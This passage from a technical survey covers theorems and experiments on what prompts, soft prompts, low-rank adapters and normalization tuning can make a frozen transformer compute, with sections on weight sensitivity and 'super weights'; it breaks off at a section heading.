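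For functions of a sequence of T vectors, the construction uses T + 2 layers. The first two layers pack the whole sequence into a single number, and each later layer computes one of the T outputs from that number. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), reduces this to three layers and proves similar theorems for recurrent networks, which have no attention.

### Prompts as programs

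A prompt can also describe a computation instead of listing a function's values. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) presents an eight-layer transformer that approximates continuous functions this way. Its first feed-forward block uses a special activation function, with which a network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. The prompt can therefore be short, but its numbers need more digits as the permitted error shrinks, because a fixed quantity of numbers with limited digits can distinguish only finitely many functions.

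*Ask, and it shall be given* proves the most general result, and its prompts are ordinary text. It constructs one finite transformer that can compute any computable function when given a suitable prompt, a property called *Turing completeness*. The transformer works like a general-purpose computer, with the prompt as its program. The prompt's length depends on the function and not on the input, while harder inputs take more steps. The transformer is also efficient, with nearly the same complexity bounds as the class of all transformers of any size.

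### Random weights instead of chosen ones

In all these proofs, the theorists choose the frozen weights to suit the purpose, so the proofs do not show that a prompt can reprogram a model trained on text in the same way. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that training on real data is unlikely to produce the weights that their proof requires.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, responded by drawing the weights at random. Their model has an embedding step, one attention head, and a final step that reads off a single number. It has no feed-forward block and no trained parts. They proved that, with probability one, soft prompts can make the model approximate every function in a broad class.

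Their prompt makes the head compute a *kernel average*, a standard statistical method for estimating a function from examples. Given inputs x₁ to xₙ with known outputs y₁ to yₙ, the estimate at a new input x is

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²) yᵢ / Σᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²).

Nearby examples count most, and h determines how quickly an example's weight falls with distance. Suppose the output is 10 at x = 0 and 20 at x = 1, and h = 0.5. At x = 0.2, the two examples get weights of 0.923 and 0.278, and the estimate is about 12.3.

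Softmax attention has the same form, since it also averages values with weights that are exponentials. What remains is to find prompt vectors with the right match scores and values. Multiplying out the square gives

−|x − xᵢ|²/2h² = x·xᵢ/h² − |xᵢ|²/2h² − |x|²/2h².

The last term is the same for every example, so it cancels in the fraction. The other two are easy to match. Hsu and Lai embed the input as x followed by a 1 and zeros. Let W combine the frozen query and key matrices, and let d be the number of coordinates in x. The match score between the input and a prompt vector pᵢ is then x·(W₁pᵢ) + w₂·pᵢ, where W₁ is the first d rows of W and w₂ is the next row. The value that the model reads from pᵢ is v·pᵢ, where v is one column of the frozen value matrix. The head therefore computes the kernel average if each prompt vector satisfies

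W₁pᵢ = xᵢ/h²,

w₂·pᵢ = −|xᵢ|²/2h² + β,

v·pᵢ = yᵢ.

For the example at x = 1, the right-hand sides are 4, −2 + β and 20. The kernel average has no counterpart to the input's attention to itself. Adding the constant β to every prompt vector's score reduces that attention by dividing the input's weight relative to the prompt vectors by e^β. If the input's own score and value were both zero, the model would return about 7.0 with β = 0 and 12.3 with β = 10.

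Each prompt vector must satisfy d + 2 linear equations, and the number of unknowns equals the model's width. A solution exists for any right-hand side if the d + 2 rows of weights on the left are linearly independent. Random Gaussian weights meet this condition with probability one, because otherwise a random vector would have to fall exactly into a lower-dimensional subspace. The condition does not involve the target function, so the same random weights work for every target. The solution is specific to those weights, so a prompt made for one random model does not work for another.

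With n examples, and therefore n prompt vectors, the expected squared error falls as

n^(−2α/(2α + D)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here D is the dimension of the surface on which the inputs lie, which can be smaller than d, and α measures the function's smoothness and equals 1 for Lipschitz functions. If α is 1 and D is 2, halving the squared error takes about four times as many vectors. If D is 10, it takes about 64 times as many. Up to the logarithmic factors, no method that learns from noisy examples can guarantee a faster rate for this class of functions.

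The vectors must also grow, because a smaller error requires a smaller h, which makes the right-hand sides of the equations larger. The size of each vector grows at most as n^(2/(2α + D)), so on a two-dimensional surface a hundred times as many examples can make each vector ten times as large. Wider random models can use smaller vectors, because more weights contribute to each equation. If the embedding and output steps are also random, this advantage eventually reverses, because the input's attention to itself becomes stronger and requires a larger β.

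In their coin-flip experiments, Genewein and colleagues had already found that soft prompts can be very effective even in untrained networks. Some of these tasks are simple, since the best predictor for a single coin of known bias gives the same probability every time. Hsu and Lai's theorem covers much more demanding functions.

In this construction, the prompt contains all the knowledge of the task, as a list of examples, and the frozen weights contribute none. A large β suppresses the input's own contribution, even for inputs far from every stored example, so the prompt determines the output everywhere. A developer who wanted a behaviorally local update would also have to store examples of the old behavior, and the model would then only approximate behavior it previously produced exactly.

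### Data that no prompt can fit

For a one-layer, one-head transformer that meets certain conditions, Wang and colleagues constructed two input–output pairs that no prompt of any length can make the model fit at the same time. The two inputs end in the same token, but the model has to produce a different output at that token for each.

The formula for a prefix's effect on a single head shows why this can be impossible. Both inputs end in the same token and so have the same query, which means the prefix moves both outputs toward the same point.

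Suppose the head originally returns (0, 0, 0) for the first input and (0, 1, 1) for the second, and the task requires (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1). The prefix must pull the output toward a point whose third coordinate is 0 to produce the first target, and toward a point whose third coordinate is 1 to produce the second. No point satisfies both, however long the prefix is. One of the conditions ensures that the feed-forward block cannot turn some other pair of outputs into the right answers.

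*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) extended this result to layers with several heads and to approximate answers. For deeper models, Wang and colleagues give conditions under which a prompt can fit data only from invertible functions, which never send two inputs to the same output. Sentiment labeling is not invertible, because many texts share one label. But their result concerns exact output vectors, and a classifier is correct whenever the right label scores highest.

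### Limits on what a prompt can store

Meyer and colleagues also proved limits on what prompts can do in transformers of any depth with arbitrary weights. They assume that each prompt vector has size at most r, and that moving the prompt a small distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. Nearby prompts then have nearly the same effect, so only a finite number of prompts have noticeably different effects. If there are many more possible sets of outputs than such prompts, no prompt can produce most of those sets.

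If each input and output is a single vector, r is 30, L is 100 and the permitted error is 1, the limit is about 3.95 outputs per prompt vector (log(9,000)/log(10)). With a prompt of 100 vectors, the share of possible outputs some prompt can produce falls exponentially once there are more than about 395 inputs. Increasing L to a trillion raises this threshold only to about 1,395. The number of arbitrary answers a prompt can fix therefore grows at most in proportion to its length.

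Their other theorem sets a ceiling that holds at every prompt length. Attention averages over the tokens, so the effect of a very long prompt depends on the proportions of different vectors in it, and beyond some length, longer prompts can do almost nothing that shorter ones cannot. Meyer and colleagues present this as the first formal proof that transformers degrade in long contexts, which other researchers had observed in practice. However, the ceiling is roughly (2Lr)ᵈ, where d is now the width of the model. For a width of 768, with r at 30 and L at only 1, this is more than 10¹³⁶⁵ examples. The true ceiling may be far lower, but a limit this large cannot explain why real models lose track of long documents.

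These theorems limit how much information a prompt can store, but not how many inputs it can affect. Switching a model to a task it can already perform, as the one-vector prefixes did with the sorting model, takes very little information but affects every input. A memory limit restricts how many answers a prompt can set independently, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer stays the same.

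### Text prompts that are too short or too long

Text prompts face further limits because their vectors come from a fixed vocabulary. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts whose length is at most a fixed power of the answer's length. They proved that for some sets of questions and some level of loss, no transformer can reach that loss on every possible set of answers with such prompts.

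Frozen weights and a fixed vocabulary limit how strongly any single token can attract attention. A prompt much shorter than the answer therefore loses influence as the answer grows, until it barely changes the average loss per token. A prompt much longer than the answer leaves the question with little influence, so the model gives nearly the same probabilities for any two questions with the same length and the same last token.

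Prompts proportional in length to the answer can avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues prove this only for some transformers. They give no practical threshold for either problem because the constants depend on the transformer, so a developer cannot use their theorems to determine whether a given prompt of a few thousand tokens is too long.

### How both sets of theorems can be true

The positive and negative results do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions.

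| Result | Frozen weights | Prompt | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, universality | Chosen for one L and one ε | Soft, fixed length | Reaches all Lipschitz functions of sequences |
| Petrov and colleagues | Chosen once for all functions | Prefix; length and vector size grow | One head reaches all continuous functions on a hypersphere |
| *Ask, and it shall be given* | Chosen once for all functions | Text, one finite prompt per function | Reaches all computable functions |
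| Hsu and Lai | Random, one attention layer | Soft; length and vector size grow | Reaches a broad class of functions of one vector |
| Wang and colleagues, limits | One layer, under stated conditions | Soft, any length | Cannot fit some pairs of examples |
| Meyer and colleagues | Arbitrary | Soft, bounded vector size | Stores a limited number of answers |
| Yu and colleagues | Arbitrary | Text, length limited by the answer's | Cannot produce every set of answers |

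Depth explains why the results on one-layer models conflict. Hsu and Lai's input is a single vector, so different inputs produce different queries and draw different mixtures from the prompt. In Wang and colleagues' counterexample, the inputs differ only in an earlier token, so the prompt acts on the same query for each input. A second layer can solve this problem if the first has moved information about the earlier token to the last position. The first two layers in Petrov and colleagues' construction for sequences move information in this way.

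Meyer and colleagues' ceiling does not rule out universal approximation because it assumes a fixed bound r on the size of the prompt vectors. As the permitted error shrinks, Petrov and colleagues increase λ, and Hsu and Lai increase β and 1/h², so their vectors eventually exceed any fixed r. Even without this growth, Hsu and Lai's construction is compatible with the limit proportional to prompt length, since it uses one prompt vector for each stored example.

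Numerical precision matters in a similar way. The universality proofs use real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round. A soft vector of 4,096 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, contains at most 65,536 bits, so there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, and they can produce only finitely many functions. Petrov lists rounding among the issues that the proofs ignore, along with the normalization steps in real transformers, which rescale vectors and so make very large ones harder to use.

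Turing completeness is compatible with the limits on text prompts because it depends on how the weights are chosen. Yu and colleagues point out that the Turing-complete transformer is a special construction, similar to an earlier one that used *hard attention*. Hard attention puts all the attention on the best match, so a relevant token keeps its influence however long the text becomes, whereas with ordinary softmax and bounded match scores its influence fades as the text grows.

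Some constructions are also far too large to build. Meyer and colleagues calculated the prompt length required by a different universality theorem, which Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu and colleagues published in 2025. For two examples of two tokens each, at the width of a small language model and with a generous error tolerance, the prompt would need more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ entries.

### Trained models and trained prompts

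An existence proof shows that a suitable prompt exists for some model, but not which functions a particular trained language model can compute with a prompt of practical length. Petrov and colleagues describe this inverse problem as considerably more difficult. It is also unknown whether training on internet text makes models universal approximators through prompting. Hsu and Lai's result makes it more plausible that universality does not need special weights, but their model lacks feed-forward blocks, residual connections, normalization and multiple heads. They note that adding such parts usually increases what a network can do when the weights can be chosen, but that this is less obvious when the weights are random and only the prompt can change.

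Training can also fail to find a good prompt that exists. Hsu and Lai tested this with noisy examples of a smooth function on the surface of a sphere, comparing prompts calculated from their equations with prompts trained by gradient descent. When only the attention weights were random, the trained prompts did slightly better. When the embedding and output steps were random too, training produced no useful prompts, while the calculated prompts worked about as well as the kernel average. Hsu and Lai attribute this failure to the large random weights, which pushed the match scores into a range that gradient descent could not handle.

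This makes it harder to interpret experiments in which a prefix fails. When a model failed to learn the double histogram with the 12-vector prefix, there may have been no suitable prefix of that length, or training may have failed to find one. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a text prompt of limited length can reach a given loss is *NP-complete*, even for a single question and answer. An efficient method that always worked would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known. Practical search methods can still find good prompts in many cases, but their failure does not prove that none exists.

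The same uncertainty affects safety testing. Petrov and colleagues ask whether developers can prevent undesirable behavior in a transformer at all if the right prompt can make it compute any function. They add that real models may not have the attention matrices that their proof requires. Until someone can calculate what a given trained model can be prompted to do, testers who find no harmful prompt can't tell whether the frozen weights rule one out or their search was too weak.

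## How much rank an adapter needs to replace a model's behavior

Theorists can calculate what rank is enough for a low-rank adapter to turn one network into another. These results give a point of comparison for the adapters developers use, which have far lower ranks. The results don't show which inputs an adapter of a given rank will affect.

### Which inputs a low-rank update leaves alone

Take one linear layer of width D, which turns an input vector x into Wx. A rank-one adapter consists of two vectors, a and b, and the layer now computes

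Wx + b(a·x).

A rank-1 adapter adds b scaled by the dot product a·x, so the output stays exactly the same only for inputs perpendicular to a. A rank-r adapter has r independent directions in place of a, and it leaves the output unchanged only for inputs perpendicular to all of them. These inputs form a subspace of dimension D − r.

With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 16, this subspace has 4,080 dimensions. An input drawn from a continuous distribution over the whole space still has probability zero of falling exactly in it, just as a random point in a room almost never lies exactly on a given plane. For an input pointing in a random direction, the adapter's 16 directions contain about 16/4,096 of the squared length, or a sixteenth of the length. Whether the resulting change is within a developer's tolerance depends on how large the entries of A and B are, which rank doesn't limit.

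The inputs to a real layer do not point in random directions. If they all have a first coordinate of 1 and a is (1, 0, …, 0), then a·x is 1 for every input, and the rank-one adapter adds b to every output, just as a bias would. A developer can also choose an a that is perpendicular to particular inputs, so that the adapter adds nothing to their outputs. Methods that project updates away from protected inputs use this idea.

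### Adapters on a stack of linear layers

Adapters on several layers add up. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, first worked out how for a network with no nonlinear steps. Its L square weight matrices multiply to a single matrix, W_L⋯W₁, and the adapters should turn this product into a target matrix W̄. The gap to close is

E = W̄ − W_L⋯W₁.

Like any matrix, E stretches inputs by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions. These amounts, from largest to smallest, are its *singular values*. Zeng and Lee proved that with an adapter of rank R on each layer, the smallest achievable error is the (RL + 1)th singular value of E. The error is the largest distance between the adapted output and the target output over all inputs of length 1.

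Two layers are enough to show the idea of the proof. With updates Δ₁ and Δ₂, the product changes by

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁).

Each term on the right contains a factor of rank at most R, so the sum has rank at most 2R. With L layers, the same expansion has L terms and rank at most RL. By a classical theorem of Eckart and Young, the best rank-RL approximation to a matrix keeps its RL largest singular values, and its error equals the next largest singular value, so the adapters' error cannot be smaller than that.

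They can do equally well. Split the best approximation into two parts, E₁ and E₂, each of rank R, and choose

Δ₁ = W₂⁻¹E₁ and Δ₂ = E₂(W₁ + Δ₁)⁻¹.

Substituting these into the expansion gives exactly E₁ + E₂. This choice requires W₂ and W₁ + Δ₁ to be invertible. Zeng and Lee assume the corresponding condition for L layers and show that random matrices satisfy it with probability one.

For example, suppose the width is 4 and the gap's singular values are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Rank-one adapters on two layers can remove the 8 and the 4, which leaves an error of 2. Rank-two adapters on the same layers can match the target exactly.

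In a network with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, adapters of rank 4,096/32 = 128 are enough to match any single-layer target. They contain about 33.6 million numbers in total, twice as many as the target matrix but only a sixteenth as many as the frozen network. With rank 16, the 32 adapters can change the overall map by a matrix of rank at most 512, so inputs in a subspace of at least 3,584 dimensions keep their original outputs. This guarantee depends on the network being linear.

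### ReLU networks and transformers

Zeng and Lee extend the result to ReLU networks by also letting the biases change. If the inputs are bounded, a large enough bias keeps every number entering a ReLU positive, and ReLU passes positive numbers unchanged. A group of frozen layers then acts as one linear map, which the adapters can adjust as before. Only the ReLU in the last layer of each group still has an effect, and that layer's bias matches the target's.

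If the frozen network is M times as deep as the target, each target layer gets a group of M frozen layers. For randomly drawn weights, the required rank is at most

width × target depth ÷ frozen depth.

To match an 8-layer target, a 32-layer network of width 4,096 therefore needs an adapter rank of 4,096 × 8/32 = 1,024. If the target is as deep as the frozen network, the formula gives full rank. A target close to the frozen network can need a much lower rank, because the required rank depends on the rank of the difference between each target layer and the product of the matrices in its group.

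The construction removes most of the frozen network's nonlinear steps and uses its weights mainly as invertible matrices. The adapted network retains what the frozen network learned in training only if the target happens to share it. An adapter with enough rank can therefore completely replace the behavior of a frozen core.

For transformers, Zeng and Lee proved that adapters of rank D/2 are enough to turn one model into another of the same size, where D is the length of the token vectors. Half of D is enough because attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, and two adapters of rank R, one on each matrix, can change that product by rank 2R. The same reasoning applies to the value and output matrices. Most feed-forward matrices can stay frozen because the neighboring attention matrices can compensate for them.

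Besides adapters on the attention matrices, this theorem requires trainable feed-forward biases and adapters on the last feed-forward matrix and the output layer. It also assumes a model with no residual connections, in which each head has its own D × D matrices. Real transformers have much narrower heads and a residual stream that carries each vector past the block, so D/2 is not an established threshold for them.

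At a width of 4,096, the theorems give these ranks:

| Frozen network | Target | Sufficient rank | Numbers in each adapter, relative to its matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 linear layers | 1 linear layer | 128 | 6.25% |
| 32 ReLU layers | 1 ReLU layer | 128 | 6.25% |
| 32 ReLU layers | 8 ReLU layers | 1,024 | 50% |
| Transformer | Transformer of the same size | 2,048 | 100% |

In the last row, A and B together have as many entries as the matrix they modify, so the adapter saves nothing over retraining that matrix.

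Zeng and Lee tested the results on networks of width 16. For a 4-layer ReLU network and a 2-layer target, the formula gives rank 8, and the error was close to zero at rank 8 and above. At lower ranks, adapters trained by gradient descent had lower error than those calculated from the proof. In small transformers, however, trained adapters improved little as the rank increased, and they fell behind the calculated ones.

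### The ranks that developers use

Developers rarely use ranks close to these. Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters on GPT-3, which has a width of 12,288. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Google's Gemma-2-9B, whose sizes range from 0.048% to 0.387% of the model's parameter count. Zeng and Lee cite a project that used rank 64 for models with 13 to 65 billion weights.

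Low-rank adapters often work as well as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) reports tests of ranks from 2 to 64 on two image models. Raising the rank above 4 brought no improvement, and the results were indistinguishable from those of full fine-tuning.

Raising an adapter's rank can reduce its accuracy. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites an experiment on the language model Phi3 with 15,000 training examples, in which doubling the rank from 16 to 32 lowered average accuracy on eight commonsense tasks from 81.8% to 80.3%. This result is consistent with Zeng and Lee's theorems, which concern the functions an adapter can represent. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) treats the number of examples an adapter of a given rank needs to learn well as a separate question.

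Low ranks succeed because a developer usually wants a modest change to a model that already does most of the task, and measures success only on inputs from that task. The theorems require an exact match to an arbitrary network on every permitted input.

### Rank and the reach of a change

An adapter below these thresholds cannot turn the frozen model into every possible target, but it could still change most of the model's behavior. The theorems limit which functions the adapted model can compute. Behavioral locality depends on where the function learned in training differs from the original.

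Suppose a developer wants to change a single linear layer's outputs for 1,000 linearly independent inputs, and the 1,000 desired changes are also linearly independent. The update must then have rank at least 1,000, even if the output changes for no other input the model ever receives. By contrast, adding the same vector to every output requires only rank one if the inputs share a constant nonzero coordinate. Like Meyer and colleagues' memory limits for prompts, rank limits how many independent changes an update can make but not how many inputs each change affects.

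Training data does not settle the question either. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers an update T to one matrix whose inputs come from frozen layers. If the columns of H are the vectors that reach this matrix on the training examples, the training loss depends on T only through the product TH. Any two updates with the same TH give identical predictions on the training data.

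For example, suppose that the third coordinate is zero in every training input, and that two rank-one updates have the same b but different a, one with a = (1, 0, 0) and the other with a = (1, 0, 5). The updates have the same rank and the same effect on every training input, so neither rank nor training loss can be used to tell them apart. But on the input (0, 0, 1), the first changes nothing and the second adds 5b.

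Nguyen-Chi and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the update's singular values, which favors low-rank solutions. In this example, it would also favor the first update, because the second is about five times as large. But the penalty depends only on the weights, not on which inputs to protect. If the only training input were (1, 0, 1), the smallest update that adds b to its output would have a = (0.5, 0, 0.5), which would also change the output for (0, 0, 1).

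### How much rank an attention head needs

The ranks in Zeng and Lee's theorems are high partly because the adapter has to work for every input. In *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, Conangla Planes (2026) instead studies how closely a low-rank update can reproduce a target on inputs from one task. The target is an attention head whose query matrix has received an unrestricted update Δ. Each candidate is the same head with an update of rank r to that matrix. The error is the KL divergence between the target's attention proportions and the candidate's, averaged over the task's inputs.

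The first step bounds this divergence in terms of the match scores. Let d be the list of differences between the candidate's and the target's scores, minus their average, which doesn't affect softmax. The divergence is at most the smaller of |d|²/4 and √2·|d|. This bound grows quadratically when |d| is small and linearly when it is large.

The second step relates the scores to rank. Conangla Planes weights Δ by the queries and keys that occur in the task:

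D* = G^(1/2) Δ Σ^(1/2).

Here Σ measures how strongly the task's inputs use each query direction, and G measures how much each direction affects the scores, given the task's keys. Let T_r be the sum of the squared singular values of D* after the first r. If the queries and keys are statistically independent, some rank-r update has an average divergence of at most

min(T_r/4, √(2T_r)).

Suppose that Δ has three directions with singular values 10, 1 and 0.2, that the task never uses the first, and that the weighting leaves the other two unchanged. The singular values of D* are then 1, 0.2 and 0. A rank-one update that keeps the direction with value 1 leaves T₁ = 0.04, so its average divergence is at most 0.01. A rank-one update chosen by raw size would keep the unused direction with value 10, which would raise the bound to 0.26.

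This helps explain why low ranks are often enough, but the measure leaves out inputs from outside the task. Such an input might have a large component along the direction with value 10. The full update and the good rank-one update would then produce very different attention, although they nearly agree throughout the task.

Conangla Planes also proves lower bounds, which no rank-r update can beat, but these can be very loose. With plausible constants, the upper and lower bounds can differ by a factor of about 20,000. In ordinary attention, queries and keys come from the same text and may not be independent, and the version of the theorem that allows for this needs more constants.

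Softmax can reduce the required rank further. Scores of 10 and 0 put almost all the attention on the first token, as do scores of 20 and 0, so an adapter need not reproduce large scores exactly. For one specially built family of targets, matching the scores takes rank k, but an update of rank k − ⌊k/3⌋ (6 when k is 9) can bring the attention arbitrarily close to its limiting pattern.

In practice, one query adapter often serves all the heads in a layer, so a rank-one update can change the attention in every head. The theorems cover only the attention proportions, because the value matrices and later layers may amplify or cancel a difference in them.

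### What training reaches

All these bounds concern the best adapter of a given rank, which training may not find. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (Rushka and Klabjan, 2026) models training as *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and solves the resulting equations for two simple losses.

One loss measures the distance between BA and a given matrix. If training starts from matrices aligned with the given matrix's singular directions, BA converges to the best approximation its rank allows, which is the limit set by the Eckart–Young theorem. Rushka and Klabjan know of no exact solution for the usual random starting point.

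The other loss depends only on the trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Training must make the trace of BA equal the trace of a given n × n matrix. Both an unrestricted update and a low-rank one reach zero loss, even at rank one, but they reach different matrices. Relative to the size of the unrestricted solution, the expected squared distance between the two is

(n² + n − 2)/(nr + 2).

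For n = 100, this is 99 at rank one and about 10 at rank ten. The typical distance at rank one is therefore about ten times the size of the unrestricted solution, although the loss is zero in both cases.

A 2 × 2 example shows how this can affect outputs. If the required trace is 4, unrestricted training from zero gives a matrix that doubles every input. Rank-one training that starts with A = (1, 1) and B = 0 gives a matrix whose four entries are all 2. This matrix sends (1, −1) to (0, 0), while the unrestricted solution sends it to (2, −2). The difference comes from the starting value of A, which LoRA normally draws at random.

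The trace is a much cruder target than a language model's loss on its training examples, but the result still shows that a low-rank update need not approximate full fine-tuning to reach the same training loss.

### Normalization layers and last layers

Some add-ons change only the *normalization layers* that many networks contain. These layers bring their numbers to a standard mean and spread, then multiply each by a trainable *gain* and add a trainable *shift*, neither of which can combine different numbers. Jonathan Frankle, David Schwab and Ari Morcos found in 2020 that training only the gains and shifts in an image classifier with random weights gave accuracy far above guessing, though these values seem even less capable of replacing a network.

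Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, showed that choosing only the normalization gains and shifts of a random ReLU network can make it compute exactly the same function as any target network of width d and half the depth. The random network's layers alternate between widths d² and d. The result holds with probability one for inputs of length at most 1, if the target's weight matrices are also bounded in size. The proof treats the mean and spread in each normalization layer as constants.

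As in Zeng and Lee's proof, which borrowed the technique, large shifts keep every ReLU active and later shifts cancel their effect. Two random layers then compute W₂ΓW₁x, where Γ is a diagonal matrix containing the gains. Multiplying this out gives

W₂ΓW₁ = γ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + γ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

with one term for each of the d² hidden units. Here uᵢ is a column of W₂, vᵢᵀ is a row of W₁ and γᵢ is the unit's gain. The frozen weights thus supply d² random rank-one matrices, and the gains determine how much of each to use. A d × d target has d² entries, so there are as many unknowns as equations. Giannou and colleagues prove that the equations almost surely have a solution.

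With d = 64, each pair of random layers has 524,288 frozen weights and 4,096 gains in its wide layer. With the right gains, the pair can reproduce any 64 × 64 matrix within the size limit. The gains are less than 1% of the network's parameters and are in a fixed location, but choosing their values replaces the network's entire function.

The theorem does not show that training would find the right gains, and Giannou and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to transformers. The theorem requires d² gains for every target layer because the match must be exact, but updates of only tens of parameters can change what a trained language model does.

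Training only the last layers can adjust whole weight matrices, but the frozen layers can still limit what the model can compute. Suppose the frozen first layer just applies ReLU to its two inputs. It turns both (−1, −2) and (−3, −1) into (0, 0), so the later layers must give both the same output. Zeng and Lee proved that if a ReLU network has random frozen weights, then with probability one no setting of the layers after the first makes it match a one-layer target exactly.

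In the 32-layer network of width 4,096, the last 31 layers contain about 520 million weights. Retraining all of them cannot produce an exact match, but rank-128 adapters with 33.6 million parameters, plus trainable biases, can. The limit is on which inputs the model can treat differently, so retraining the last layers can still change the output for both inputs in the example together, or for every input at once.

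The limit also depends on what the frozen layers preserve. Zeng and Lee tested this with eight layers of width 16. In a random network, tuning the last layers left a much larger error than using LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters. When they first trained the network partway toward the target, tuning the last layers worked considerably better, but still not as well as LoRA.

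## Why the size of a weight change does not measure the change in behavior

A model's outputs are much more sensitive to some directions of weight change than to others, so two updates of the same size can have very different effects. For small updates, a formula gives the effect of a change in each direction. Experiments on language models show how large the differences can be.

### A rule for small updates

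Suppose an update adds Δ, a list of small numbers, to a model's weights. For one input x, let h(y) be the list of derivatives of ln p(y|x) with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of output y changes as each weight moves. If H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives, the updated log-probability is approximately

ln q(y|x) ≈ ln p(y|x) + h(y)·Δ + ½ΔᵀH(y)Δ.

The KL divergence is the average of ln p − ln q over outputs drawn from the original model. Writing E for that average gives

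KL(p ‖ q) ≈ −E[h]·Δ − ½ΔᵀE[H]Δ.

The probabilities of all outputs sum to one whatever the weights are, so their derivatives sum to zero. The derivative of p is p·h, so E[h] = 0 and the first term disappears. Differentiating again gives E[hhᵀ] + E[H] = 0, so −E[H] equals E[hhᵀ]. The result is

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F = E[hhᵀ].

F, the *Fisher matrix*, measures how sensitive the outputs are to each direction of weight change. Suppose the sensitivity is 100 in one direction and 0.0001 in another. A step of 0.1 in the first direction gives a divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The same step in the other direction gives 0.0000005 nats. By the bound from Hossen and colleagues, a divergence of 0.5 nats could change a model's expected score by up to 50 percentage points, while 0.0000005 nats could change it by at most 0.05 points.

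A developer who wants to keep the divergence below 0.02 could therefore move the weights by only 0.02 in the sensitive direction. In the other direction, the limit given by the formula would be 20, although the formula may no longer be accurate for a step that large.

Sensitivity varies even more widely in real models. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) estimated a closely related score for individual entries of adapters on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-3B. The scores spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

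Sensitivity also depends on how weights change together. In the earlier example, a hidden unit with weights 2 and 3 and an input of 5 has an output of 30. Changing the weights to 2.2 and 3.3 raises the output to 36.3, while a change of the same size, to 2.2 and 2.7, lowers it only to 29.7. The off-diagonal entries of F record such interactions, but for a model with 7.6 billion weights, F has about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers usually estimate only the diagonal.

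Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, explain why many weights have low sensitivity. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a weight affects them only if changing it shifts the logits of likely tokens by different amounts. Suppose that after "She drank a cup of" a model gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of 50% each. If increasing a weight raises both logits at a rate of 2, the weight has zero sensitivity here. If it raises them at rates of 3 and 1, its sensitivity is the variance of those rates, which is 1.

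In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average sensitivity at a single token was 16% of what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. A change in a weight thus tends to affect the likely tokens in similar ways.

The rule holds only for small changes. In the earlier example of a bias on a token with a probability of 1%, the sensitivity is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. For an increase of 0.1 in the bias, the rule gives a divergence of 0.0000495, close to the exact value of 0.0000512. For an increase of 3, it gives 0.045, less than a third of the exact value of 0.145.

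The Fisher matrix also depends on the input. A model's output can have zero sensitivity to a weight on the training data but high sensitivity to it on other inputs, as with the two rank-one updates that differed only on a coordinate unused in training.

### One number that can ruin a model

The *super weight* is an extreme case of sensitivity. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single weight to zero can destroy a language model's ability to generate text. This can raise *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, about a thousandfold, which adds about 6.9 nats to that average.

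Researchers at Apple found that removing one weight, which they call a super weight, from Llama-7B makes the model's output meaningless, while removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, reduces quality only slightly. The super weight is in the second matrix of an early feed-forward block. It produces a very large value in the residual stream, and later layers carry that value forward whatever the prompt is. This value keeps down the probabilities of common words such as "the", which rise sharply without it.

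Freezing the core does not protect a model against this kind of failure. An adapter's product BA can be zero everywhere except at the super weight's position, where it equals minus the super weight. This rank-one adapter would cancel the super weight without changing the frozen file.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the published super weights to zero in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. In OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 61% to 27%, close to guessing. In the larger OLMo-7B, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy fell only from 73% to 61%. A multiple-choice score can greatly understate the damage, because a model that can no longer write normal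 text may still rank four given answers fairly well.

Subramanian and colleagues removed weights selected by size from five other models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models. However, Yu and colleagues locate super weights by the large activations those weights cause, so a search by size may have missed any super weights in these five models.

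Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest, and accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to 26%. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix, accuracy rose to 64%.

### Thirteen trained numbers

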